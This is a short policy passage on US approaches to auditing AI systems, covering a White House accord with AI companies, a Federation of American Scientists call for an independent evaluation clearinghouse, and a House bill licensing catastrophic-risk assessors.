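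American policymakers have mostly concentrated on who checks AI systems. An accord between the White House and large AI companies, released on 29 September 2026, calls for outside auditors or evaluators. According to Desai, it doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two companies could both comply after checks of very different quality. The day before the accord's release, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued that safety claims still rested entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they had selected.

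*The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have licensed assessors review how very large developers manage catastrophic risk. It defines that risk by the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. Even a rigorous review could therefore leave out smaller harms, such as a hospital's deleted records and wrong doses.
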